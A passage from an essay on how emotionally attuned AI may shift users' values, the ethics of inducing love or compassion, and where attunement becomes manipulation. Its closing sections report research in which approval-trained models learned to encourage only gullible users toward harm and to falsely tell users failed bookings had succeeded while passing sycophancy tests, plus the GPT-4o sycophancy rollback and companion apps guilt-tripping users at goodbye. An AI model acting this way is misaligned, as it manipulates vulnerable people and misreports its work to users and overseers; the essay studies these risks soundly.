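A system trained to maximise Bob's ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he would have refused at the start. The same calculation could describe someone who at first resents giving up evenings with friends for a companion app but later prefers the app, or someone who hates running but comes to love it. The calculation therefore cannot show which changes are bad.

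Changing whose ratings count does not solve the problem. If only Bob's original wishes count, the system leaves him alone, but it would also keep an existing believer in his beliefs after he began to doubt them. If only his final wishes count, converting him raises the system's score in a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find faults in all of them. One of the most cautious rules permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI, so the system can do nothing in Bob's case.

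Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers should train for long-term wellbeing, because immediate ratings miss harms that build up over many conversations. They also describe harms that appear only across a society. For example, if people take their grief and anger to a private AI, communities may lose some of the shared emotion that leads to public action. But looking further ahead also has a drawback. In Bob's case, converting him becomes worthwhile only when the AI looks at least three steps ahead. Looking only one step ahead avoids this but rewards clickbait, which gets attention now and loses trust later.

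### Whether the loop narrows what people think

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), applies the feedback loop to a whole population. In their mathematical model, one AI learns from everyone's beliefs and everyone learns from the AI. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. The group becomes confident of something false when:

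(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

*N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a billion users would not make this outcome certain.

The researchers looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 of people's conversations with ChatGPT models through another website. They mainly measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test, but when they tracked the heaviest users individually, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). They don't know why the trend turned.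 A new version may attract different questions, and people's messages to a chatbot are a poor guide to their values.

They also had a small language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority. On all four topics, opinions ended up close to one extreme. However, simulated people may behave more like the model than like the people they represent. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that AI agents often failed to express the values researchers had assigned them, then changed comparatively little during discussions. If agents start with the wrong values, we can learn little about human society from their later agreement.

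### A simulated society in which everyone has an assistant

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) simulates a society of 1,000 people using equations instead of language models. Each person has a personal assistant and values represented by 60 numbers. At every step, these values change slightly, partly at random and partly by moving towards the neighbours' values, whatever currently suits the society, and the assistant's picture of the person. That picture is a running average of the person's past values, so it is always a little out of date, and an assistant that follows it faithfully pulls its user back towards values they used to hold.

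If social conditions change at a steady speed *v*, a person's values trail behind by:

lag = *v* × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × *w*)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its picture, and *w* is how fast the person learns from experience. With the paper's default settings (*v* = 0.002, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant's influence (0.04). If the assistant updates its picture five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.048.

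The problem is clearer when the environment changes suddenly. In one run, people with weakly influential assistants adapted quickly, while those with strongly influential ones were still badly adapted and still using their assistants at the end. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but under their equations, people in a stable environment eventually catch up. With the default settings, the slow part of the recovery takes about 46 steps to close almost two-thirds of the gap when α is 0.1, and about 128 steps when α is 0.5. The run ended 120 steps after the change, which may be why the second group appeared trapped.

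Sycophancy could worsen the problem by hiding how outdated the assistant's picture of its user's values has become. In the model, people use an assistant less as the gap between that picture and their actual values grows. With the default settings, a gap of 0.5 gives a 29% chance of use, but the chance rises to 78% if sycophancy hides four-fifths of the gap. An emotionally attuned assistant that makes its user feel understood might have the same effect.

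The slowdown can also spread to institutions. If institutions adapt to people's values as fast as people learn, the assistants cut the pace of social change from a half to a third of what outside conditions alone would produce. The assistants can also make groups more alike, because developers build their own values into them. Suppose two groups that never meet are suited to opposite values, +1 and −1, and the developer's values lie midway between them. If the developer's values count as much as the user's in the assistant's picture, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5.

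None of the settings comes from data on real users, and a step does not correspond to any particular length of time. The simulation therefore shows how an assistant could slow change, but not whether real ones do. It also assumes society is changing for the better. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, if society were abandoning human rights protections, it would be good for assistants to keep people attached to their older values.

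### Why nobody can yet give a figure

The best reason to expect small effects is that they fade quickly. If a chatbot shifts a daily user's priorities for half an hour each day, only about 3% of daily users are affected at a random waking moment. But people often consult a chatbot because they have something to decide, so more of their important choices may fall within that half hour than would by chance.

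Self-selection makes surveys of users' values harder to interpret, as it does surveys of their loneliness. It also limits what experiments can show, because participants discuss the subjects researchers give them, whereas at home they can choose the subject and stop using a chatbot that annoys them.

Families, employers, news and other chatbots also influence people's values. These influences might cancel out a small effect from AI, or the effect might spread further if users pass their new priorities on to friends.

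As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a representative population's values both before and after it adopted emotionally attuned AI. The latest wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, largely before ChatGPT's release, so it provides a partial baseline. A later wave could show that values had changed, but the pandemic and rising prices could also have changed them.

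### A study that would supply the missing data

Researchers could start by measuring how quickly shifts fade. They would ask people to fill in a short values questionnaire at a randomly chosen time after a conversation, from five minutes to a week, and compare their answers with those of people who had not had a conversation. A few thousand participants would give a rough estimate of *r* to replace the guess in the second illustration.

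The main study would recruit a representative sample, including people who don't use chatbots, and give everyone Schwartz's full questionnaire. It would then offer some of them free access to a warm system, some a neutral one, and some nothing. Every year, the researchers would repeat the questionnaire when participants had not just used a chatbot, and test whether they would give something up for a stranger. They would compare participants by the offer they received, even if they ignored it, to avoid self-selection. Assigning the same offer to whole towns would capture effects that users pass on to their neighbours. Using several companies' systems would show whether they change people in the same direction. The results should include the spread and the extremes as well as the averages.

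Such a study would have to be very large. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group. If only one in five people accepts the offer, the average effect falls to 0.01 and the study needs about 157,000 people in each group. Adjusting for people's earlier scores could roughly halve the required number, but assigning whole towns instead of individuals would raise it again.

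Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are well placed to run randomised studies on their own users. A company could release a warmer version of its chatbot to a random half of its users a year before the rest. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, though with far fewer people. Both methods would recruit people who already use chatbots. Measuring values before adoption requires finding people who don't yet use them, and there are fewer of these people every year.

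## Deciding whether it is right to induce love or compassion

Nobody yet knows how much emotionally attuned AI changes a population's values, but the people who build and test these systems have to decide now which ones are acceptable. In universities, an ethics review board makes that decision before researchers can recruit participants. A board reviewing a plan to make people feel love or compassion would ask whether the feeling is good for them, whether they can consent to it, whether it depends on deceiving them, and whether researchers should try to make other people kinder at all. Companies can usually release a chatbot without a board's approval, but they face the same questions.

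### Whether the state is good for the person

The Loving AI team defends inducing love on the grounds that it benefits health and personal growth. Mossbridge and colleagues cite several lines of research in which even a brief self-transcendent state improved people's physical and psychological wellbeing. They add that the state includes caring about other people and seeing their perspectives. Many people find the state hard to reach, so a robot that helps them reach it would be doing what a meditation teacher does. But the people in the cited research reached the state by other means, and Mossbridge and colleagues report no follow-up of their own participants after the session.

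*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) offers a different defence of loving machines, one that doesn't require the user to feel loved. Lehman defines machine love as unconditional support that enables people to pursue their own growth. The idea comes from the psychologist Erich Fromm, who treated love as a skill with four parts. Care is active concern for someone's life and growth, and responsibility is being able and ready to respond to them. Respect means wanting them to grow in their own way and for their own sake, and knowledge is an understanding of them that deepens over time. Software could do all this without claiming to have feelings. Lehman would rather software help lonely people find one another than keep them company itself.

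Lehman used a simulation to show why a pleasant feeling is a poor guide to what someone needs. A simulated person wanders a grid looking for squares that satisfy needs, from shelter at the bottom of Maslow's hierarchy to self-actualisation at the top. Satisfaction fades with time, and the person always attends to the lowest unmet need. Squares differ in how attractive they are and how quickly they satisfy a need. Lehman then added squares for belonging that were more attractive but worked more slowly. The simulated person preferred them, stayed on them longer and met fewer needs overall. When he let an algorithm redesign the grid to maximise engagement, engagement and flourishing at first rose together. Then the algorithm filled the grid with attractive, slow-acting squares, and flourishing fell.

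The outcome follows from the rules Lehman chose, so it is not evidence about real companions. But the risk it describes is plausible, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial a month of using warm AI increased people's wish for AI companionship without improving their emotional or social health.

The best-known argument against valuing a feeling for its own sake is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with reality. If he is right, feeling loved is worth much less than being loved.

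In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002) applies a similar case to care for the elderly. He imagines grandparents who believe they are going to balls and skiing while they lie in a drab nursing-home room. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents agreed to it. He adds that anyone who doesn't mind happiness based on illusion could give lonely old people antidepressants or opiates, which would be less trouble than building robots.

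Critics of Nozick doubt that people refuse the experience machine because they value reality. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. About half of those told nothing about their real life chose to stay, as did nearly nine in ten of those told that in real life they were in prison. People may therefore resist plugging in largely because they are reluctant to give up the life they have. But about half of the first group would have left a familiar life for an unknown one just because it was real, so the result does not show that only experience matters.

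Nozick's experience machine replaces a whole life, while a guided conversation with a chatbot takes 15 minutes and the calm it brings is real. The thought experiment is therefore a much better argument against an AI companion that takes the place of friends than against a short guided meditation.

A board should therefore ask what the state leads to. Pang and colleagues identified opposing themes in their interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI. One was practising being vulnerable with an AI before trying it with a person. Another was seeing the AI as a perfect standard that human partners fail to meet, and having less patience for their imperfections. The same feeling of acceptance could precede either, so a board cannot judge from a rise in that feeling whether the system is helping its users.

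### Whether people can consent to being changed

Consent matters more when the benefit is uncertain. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) takes three conditions for valid consent from medical ethics. The person must have the capacity to decide, decide free of control by others, and know enough about what they are agreeing to. The paper also lists respect for autonomy as one of four values that relationships between people and AI assistants should not violate, alongside benefit, human flourishing and care.

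An experience that changes someone's values makes it hard to know enough. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something they could not have learned any other way and also changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is one of her examples in *Transformative Experience* (2014), and becoming a vampire is another. The usual theory of rational choice asks people to compare options by their expected value:

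expected value = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its value to the person)

According to Paul, someone facing a transformative experience cannot assign a value to the outcome, because they don't know what it will be like and may judge it by different standards afterwards. She suggests they ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

Several philosophers reply that people can learn a good deal from others who have already made the choice. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving some weight to the values a person has now and some to the values they would have later. In a simplified version with only two selves:

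value of a choice = *w* × (rating by present values) + (1 − *w*) × (rating by later values)

Suppose a woman would rate a life devoted to strangers at 2 out of 10 now and at 8 once she was living it, while she would rate her current life at 5 either way. If she gives her present values a weight of 0.7 and her later values 0.3, the new life scores 3.8 and she should decline it. With the weights reversed, it scores 6.2 and she should accept. The ratings don't determine which weights are right, and a developer has no better claim to choose them than she has. If a developer counted only the later rating, almost any successful conversion would look justified, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

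Psychedelic therapy is the closest practical precedent, because psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, can produce self-transcendent states. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011) found that volunteers who had a mystical experience on the drug remained more open to new ideas and experiences over a year later. In *Ethics and Ego Dissolution* (2021), Smith and Sisti argue that ordinary consent is therefore inadequate, and that clinicians should discuss possible changes in personality and worldview with patients beforehand, as well as the medical risks.

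A patient can learn from a longer discussion how often other people changed, in what direction and for how long, and can talk to someone who has been through it, even if the experience itself cannot be described. Developers of emotionally attuned AI do not have most of these figures, but they could at least tell people which changes researchers have and have not looked for.

The effects of a chatbot are probably much milder than those of psilocybin, but consent is harder in one respect because the relationship can develop gradually. A psychedelic session has a set date, a therapist and an end, whereas a relationship with a chatbot can start with a request for a recipe and deepen over months without anyone asking the user to agree to it. Manzini and colleagues point out that accepting terms and conditions at the start cannot cover uses that nobody anticipated, and call for research on ways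 to renew consent over time.

People must also be able to withdraw their consent. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), companion users described AI that kept trying to deepen the relationship. One woman's companion ended an essay by thanking its "human partner", then asked whether she would be willing, and a romance began. Another participant recalled that her companion's farewell conversation made her doubt her decision to leave. Someone in her position can still leave, but a company weakens the consent it relies on if it designs the farewell to change her mind.

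### What the Loving AI participants agreed to

The people who talked to Sophia knew some of what they were agreeing to. According to Mossbridge and colleagues, they all signed consent forms, knew the team was filming them, and could decide afterwards whether to make their video public. However, the recruitment flyers and emails, which an ethics board had approved, did not describe the exact purpose of the experiment, and nobody told participants that the conversation would concern self-transcendence.

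Withholding this can reduce demand effects, which is a respectable scientific reason to do it. Codes of research ethics, including the American Psychological Association's, allow concealment if the study is valuable enough, no open method would work, nobody expects the study to cause pain or severe distress, and the researchers explain the concealment afterwards.

This is a better reason for hiding the hypothesis than for hiding what the experience would be like. The team could have told participants in the consent form that the robot might lead a meditation, hold their gaze and talk about love and consciousness, and that some people find such exercises moving or unsettling. The form could also have said that the team would explain its predictions at the end. Participants might then have guessed the hypothesis a little sooner, but the questionnaire had already given them a strong hint.

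How much the omission matters depends on how the conversation affects participants. If it is only a pleasant fifteen minutes, they lost very little by not knowing. But the team hoped that robots like Sophia would help people practise reaching advanced stages of human development, and a person could reasonably want to decline that, perhaps because their religion has its own view of those stages. Researchers who expect such profound effects cannot justify the omission by calling the experience trivial. The evidence from these two experiments suggests that the risk was low, and a board could defend approving them, but it should ask for more disclosure in a longer study or one that claims to change people's values.

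### Whether the love rests on a deception

Even a well-informed adult may be making a mistake by loving something that feels nothing. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) describes an argument about care robots that Sparrow later made with Linda Sparrow. They argued that people want others to care about them, that a robot can only simulate caring, and that people have a duty to see the world accurately. They concluded that a social robot can succeed only by deceiving people.

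Sparrow raises two objections in his original paper, and they need different answers. The first is that love for a robot is unfitting. He thinks the value of an emotion depends on its object, so romantic love for an animal does not enrich a person's life, however strongly they feel it. He argues that a robot can contribute nothing to a relationship, and he considers grief for a broken robot pet to be sentimentality of a "morally deplorable sort". The second objection is that the love involves deception. Owners know they have bought a robot, but Sparrow reasons that they could not love it as they would a real dog unless they subconsciously believed that it loved them back. He thinks owners have only a weak duty to avoid this error, but designers do wrong if they intend people to make it or can foresee that they will.

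He has since extended the argument to chatbots. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* quotes him as saying that a digital companion may make people feel less lonely for a moment, but "they're still alone".

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has evidence that people still respond to a machine after learning how it works. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, describes introducing 30 children to Cog, a humanoid robot. Its main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how Cog tracked movement and imitated behaviour, including the instructions scrolling up a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. Turkle concludes that a relationship depends on what the robot feels as well as on what the person feels. In an interview with Laine Perfas (2026),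 in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, she calls the use of "I" the "original sin of chatbots", because there is nobody there for the word to refer to.

Fiction offers an answer to the charge of deception, because people weep at films without believing, even subconsciously, that anyone has died. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on philosophers' attempts to explain such emotions and denies that people who respond to robot pets are being sentimental. If he is right, Sparrow cannot infer a hidden false belief from a strong feeling. Some users also describe strong feelings without a false belief, such as one quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) who writes, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." The comparison has limits, though, because an AI companion, unlike a novel, has no set ending and can tell users that it missed them.

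Pets are a weaker precedent than they seem. People love dogs that understand little of what they say, but a dog can be hungry, frightened or pleased to see them, and Sparrow values love for pets because animals have experiences and needs. Kate Darling, who compares robots with animals in *The New Breed*, is less troubled by the bond itself. Times Higher Education quotes her as saying that her worry about sex robots is whether the company that makes them can exploit their owners, not whether they will replace human partners. Dog owners don't face that risk, because no manufacturer can charge them more for their dog's affection.

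Prayer is harder for Sparrow to dismiss. Clocksin (2023), in *Guidelines for Computational Modeling of Friendship*, notes that people have long had close and lasting relationships with literary characters, imagined beings and spiritual entities. Many believers find comfort in a God whose love they cannot verify, and few people call that deplorable. But believers think God does love them, whereas informed users do not think their chatbot does. Prayer shows that a one-sided or unprovable bond can be central to a good life, but that does not entitle a company to simulate the other party in such a bond.

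The most practical reply is to build companions that are openly artificial. *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* (Graves and Compson, 2024) cites Sharkey and Sharkey's argument that the benefits of robot companions need not depend on deception. It also cites work by Aronsson in which some elderly patients in Japan preferred a robot because they did not feel obliged to do anything for it in return. For these patients, the robot's lack of feeling was an advantage. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that a companion could reassure its user that it feels no distress when offline, so that people do not give it sympathy that a friend might need.

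Such statements help, but Turkle's observations of children suggest that they will not be enough. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm AI made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious. A developer who wants to rule out deception should therefore ask users what they believe after several weeks, and make the system less warm if many of them think it cares. Sparrow accepts that his argument would no longer hold if a robot had a real personality. Developers who are unsure whether AI can feel can still prevent it from claiming feelings they have no evidence for.

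*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a system that pretends to care deceptive, and therefore problematic unless a large enough benefit outweighs the deception. So far, that exception is hard to invoke for ordinary adults, because the best trial found that a warm manner brought no lasting gain in health. It might apply to someone with advanced dementia whom only a robot seal calms.

None of these replies answers the objection that such love is unfitting, since love that involves no false belief could still be misplaced. But that objection is a claim about how to live well, on which reasonable people disagree. A board can require a developer to be honest without deciding whether an informed adult's affection is worthwhile.

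### Whether anyone may set out to make others more compassionate

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups, so people care mainly about those near them and about the near future. Modern technology, however, lets a few people kill millions and lets billions of people damage the climate together. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity badly needs to become more moral, that traditional moral education may be too slow, and that scientists should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they had gone further, writing that if safe methods existed, there would be strong reasons to make them obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water.

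John Harris objects in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that virtue is worth little without the freedom to do wrong, which he calls the "freedom to fall", after Milton. He also doubts that anyone can strengthen good dispositions without weakening others that morality sometimes requires. A person who cannot bear to hurt anyone, for example, may fail to stop an attacker. Harris would rather improve people's reasoning, so that they can work out what is right in each case.

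Persson and Savulescu reply that a kind person who could not bring herself to torture a child is no less free than a cruel one. Someone whose compassion had been strengthened would still act for reasons and be free in the same sense. They concede that a different technique would remove freedom, and give the example of an imaginary "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the intentions of anyone about to commit a terrible crime.

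Harris would accept a chatbot that gives reasons for helping strangers and answers objections, much as a teacher does, but not one that makes people feel loved so that they will agree to a donation. The second chatbot works on people's feelings and bypasses their judgement, which comes close to manipulation under most definitions. Sophia's exercises fall between these cases because meditation and eye contact do not give reasons, but they do not push people towards any particular decision either.

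In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot shows real vice but that kindness to one deserves no praise, because virtue requires attention to what one is actually dealing with. If he is right, practising kindness on a chatbot is not in itself virtuous.

In *Love Drugs* (2020), Brian Earp and Savulescu argue that couples may have good reason to use substances such as MDMA, alongside counselling, to restore or deepen their relationship. They insist that both partners choose freely, and they worry about drugs that would keep someone attached to an abuser. They argue that love supported by drugs can still be real, because the feelings can reflect the couple's values and shared history. The closest AI equivalent would be a system that helped two partners listen to each other. A companion app instead strengthens the user's bond with the product,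 and its maker may profit from that bond even when the user would be better off leaving.

Anyone who sets out to increase compassion also has to decide what compassion requires. Graves and Compson define it as an emotional response to another's suffering that motivates a person to relieve it. Few would dispute that definition, but people disagree about what counts as relief. Graves and Compson's working definition of suffering is the experience of losing, or fearing to lose, some part of oneself. A Buddhist teacher might answer that clinging to a self causes the suffering, and so might help a widower let go of his old life, whereas a Western therapist would help him rebuild it.

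Graves and Compson warn that most AI comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, where moral thinking emphasises individual rights and avoiding harm. Many other cultures also value duties to a community, or treating people as bearers of something holy. Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot whether to tell her dying mother the prognosis. A chatbot that puts the individual's rights first will encourage her to tell, while one that gives more weight to the family's role may help the relatives keep the prognosis from her mother to spare her the burden. Both answers are compassionate. Graves and Compson want systems to allow for patients' different values, so that algorithms do not repeat the paternalism that doctors have tried to give up.

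Even an apparently uncontroversial ideal favors some values over others. The loving constitution that Maiya and colleagues gave their models includes unconditional regard for all beings, which is closer to what Schwartz calls universalism (concern for all people and nature) than to benevolence (concern for people close to oneself). Someone who believes that family comes first might not want an assistant to nudge them toward universalism.

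*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) tries to avoid imposing an ideal by setting only minimum requirements for a relationship with an assistant and letting users decide what a good one would be. This approach works for a system that people use for many purposes, but it cannot settle what a loving AI should be like, because anyone who designs a system to evoke a particular kind of love has already chosen an ideal. Users of such a system need to know what that ideal is and have a real choice about whether to pursue it.

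### A meditation guide, a warm default and a grieving teenager

An AI meditation guide that an adult has chosen to use raises the fewest problems. Meditation is a familiar practice with some evidence of benefit, each session ends, and the guide does not need to claim to love anyone. The developer should say that the exercises aim at a self-transcendent state, which tradition they come from, and that a few people find such states distressing. The developer should also advise anyone with a history of psychosis to speak to a clinician first. If a user wants to become more compassionate, she is using her freedom to change herself, so Harris's objection has little force.

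The main danger is that the guide takes on another role. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that teachers and therapists combine care with authority, and asks how the norms for such roles should apply to AI. A user who has just had the most moving experience of her life may be inclined to believe whatever the guide tells her next. The guide should not use that moment to advise her about her marriage or sell her a longer course.

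It is harder to use consent to justify making a general chatbot warm by default, because someone who wants help with a tax form has not asked for affection. Conversations that begin with a practical task can also become personal. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts to confide in it. Friendliness that suited the lesson may then encourage the user to rely on the tutor for emotional support.

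Developers can fairly object that they have to give a chatbot some manner, and that coldness put some people off in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Since no manner is neutral, a reasonable default is one that most users would still accept if they knew why the company had chosen it. Ordinary courtesy, and sympathy when someone mentions a death, would meet that standard. Telling users that the chatbot missed them probably wouldn't, and neither would quietly tuning it to make the public more compassionate, which would resemble Persson and Savulescu's fluoride example without the public vote. The company should publish what it is aiming for and let people turn the warmth down.

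The third case is a 15-year-old whose father has died and who wants a companion that will talk lovingly to her at night, perhaps in her father's voice. She may find real comfort in it, especially if she does not want to burden her mother. But her age and grief limit her capacity to consent. A parent would normally have to agree too, and that parent may also be grieving. Manzini and colleagues say that developers should not design assistants to create emotional dependence, and that this matters especially for the recently bereaved. She could also lose her father's voice a second time if the company changed or closed the service.

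Turkle worries that children may never learn to manage without such comfort. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), an essay on Turkle's book of the same name, retells her story of an eight-year-old in Chicago who talks to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT on the same phone and sees them as the same kind of thing. A teenager knows the difference, but she could still come to prefer an AI voice that will talk about her grief for as long as she wants to friends who sometimes say the wrong thing. She would then miss the chance to learn that those friends can still comfort her.

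Refusing her the companion also has a drawback. Sparrow compares robots with the human care that people ought to have, but a girl on a six-month waiting list for counselling is not getting that care. A board could reasonably approve a small trial of a more limited system, overseen by a counsellor. The system would tell her that it was software, would not imitate her father, and would help her talk to her mother or a friend. It would run for a fixed number of weeks, and she would know the end date from the start. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests easing the end of such relationships with a positive story about the companion leaving to explore other activities or relationships. That might suit an adult who enjoys role-play, but a bereaved child should not have to hear an invented reason for another departure. It would be kinder to tell her plainly that the programme has finished and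 who she can talk to now.

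## Telling emotional attunement from manipulation

An AI companion that comforts a grieving teenager and one that keeps her from logging off may use the same ability to detect that she is sad and choose words to suit. They differ in how the words influence her and whose purposes they serve, and philosophers disagree about where attunement becomes manipulation.

### Three accounts of manipulation

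Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, and the person isn't aware of this and couldn't easily discover it. Persuasion offers reasons that a person can weigh, and coercion leaves them only one reasonable option, but both happen in the open. Lying is one form of manipulation. Putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria, so that people take it without thinking, is plausibly another, though the benefit may justify it. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps people think.

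The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses instead on how the influence affects a person's mind. His 1996 definition, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the decision, and an emotion should suit the situation. For example, Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous even though his wife is faithful.

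Noggle judges whether an attempt to influence someone is manipulative by the influencer's own standards. On this view, a preacher who sincerely believes in hell does not manipulate people by frightening them with it, even if there is no hell. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this an influencer-centred account. Such an account is awkward to apply to a chatbot, which may have no standards of its own. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intention in places such as the designers' aims or the product's purpose, or asking which effects were foreseeable.

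Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wanted an account of manipulation that would cover software nobody had designed to manipulate. They describe four features a definition might use and the difficulty with each, but don't settle on one definition.

| Feature | What it means for an AI system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people earns the system more reward in training | The system may never act on the incentive |
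| Intent | The influence is part of a reliable pattern that serves some goal, not an accident | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | People don't realise how the system is trying to change them | Few people understand how any AI system works |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | Someone has to judge how the person would otherwise have changed |

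### A goodbye on which the accounts disagree

When a user says they are going to bed, an AI companion might reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" This line comes from the audit of companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025).

For Susser and colleagues, this is at most a failed attempt at manipulation, because the user can see what the line is meant to do. They suspect that people who openly try to make others feel guilty have usually tried to hide it and failed. On Noggle's account, the line is manipulative if whoever is responsible for it knows that the software won't suffer, because the user then has nothing to feel guilty about.

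Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if people notice and accept it, and coercion if people notice it but don't accept it. Neither word fits well when a message gives the user no good reason to stay in an app but doesn't stop them from closing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other theories that handle this case better, because they count pressure too weak to be coercion, such as nagging or sulking, as manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns that it fails for guilt trips.

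Other cases are clearly manipulation for Susser and colleagues but not necessarily for Noggle. An app might detect when a user is most tearful and secretly save its subscription offer for that moment. For Susser and colleagues, this is manipulation because the app exploits a weakness that the user doesn't know it is monitoring. For Noggle, it is manipulation only if the sadness leads the user to give the offer too much weight, since the offer may be accurate and the sadness appropriate.

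An evaluator therefore shouldn't use secrecy alone or false feelings alone to decide whether an AI is manipulative. A broader working definition that covers both cases is that manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. The evaluator should also measure the effects on users instead of assuming them. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can show whether a technology takes away their autonomy.

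### Why approval training favours warmth and agreement

A company can end up with a manipulative chatbot even if none of its staff wants one. Language models learn from novels and internet text, which contain plenty of manipulation. Developers then train them to give replies that people approve of. A user can tell at once whether a reply feels kind, but may not discover for weeks, if ever, that it was wrong. People therefore reward warmth and agreement more reliably than accuracy.

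Training on individual users' approval can also teach a model to treat some of them worse than others. In an invented example, 2% of users are easily led and want encouragement to do something harmful. Honest advice pleases 30% of them and 80% of everyone else. Encouragement pleases 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. The average approval is then:

honest advice for everyone = 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

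encouragement for everyone = 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116

encouragement only for the easily led = 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

A model trained to maximise approval would learn to encourage only the people it could lead astray. The gain in approval is tiny, and anyone who checked a random sample of conversations would find good advice in 98% of them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can teach a model to manipulate users. They repeatedly trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent and gave a thumbs-up for being encouraged to give in, the model learned to encourage those users while still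 advising the others properly.

In another setting, the model tried to book flights with a tool that failed. Since users disliked hearing about errors, it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training helped little. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy.

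These November 2024 experiments used small models and simulated users, some of them far-fetched. They still show that training on user approval can reward manipulation and that average test scores can hide it. Five months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

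OpenAI said in early May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. It later promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

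The update combined several changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause, and OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out susceptible users. But the trial shows why users' approval is a poor safeguard. OpenAI released the sycophantic version to everyone partly because users who tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o and later replaced it with GPT-5, but tests of 11 models by Cheng and colleagues suggest the wider problem continued.

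### Whether training for warmth lowers accuracy

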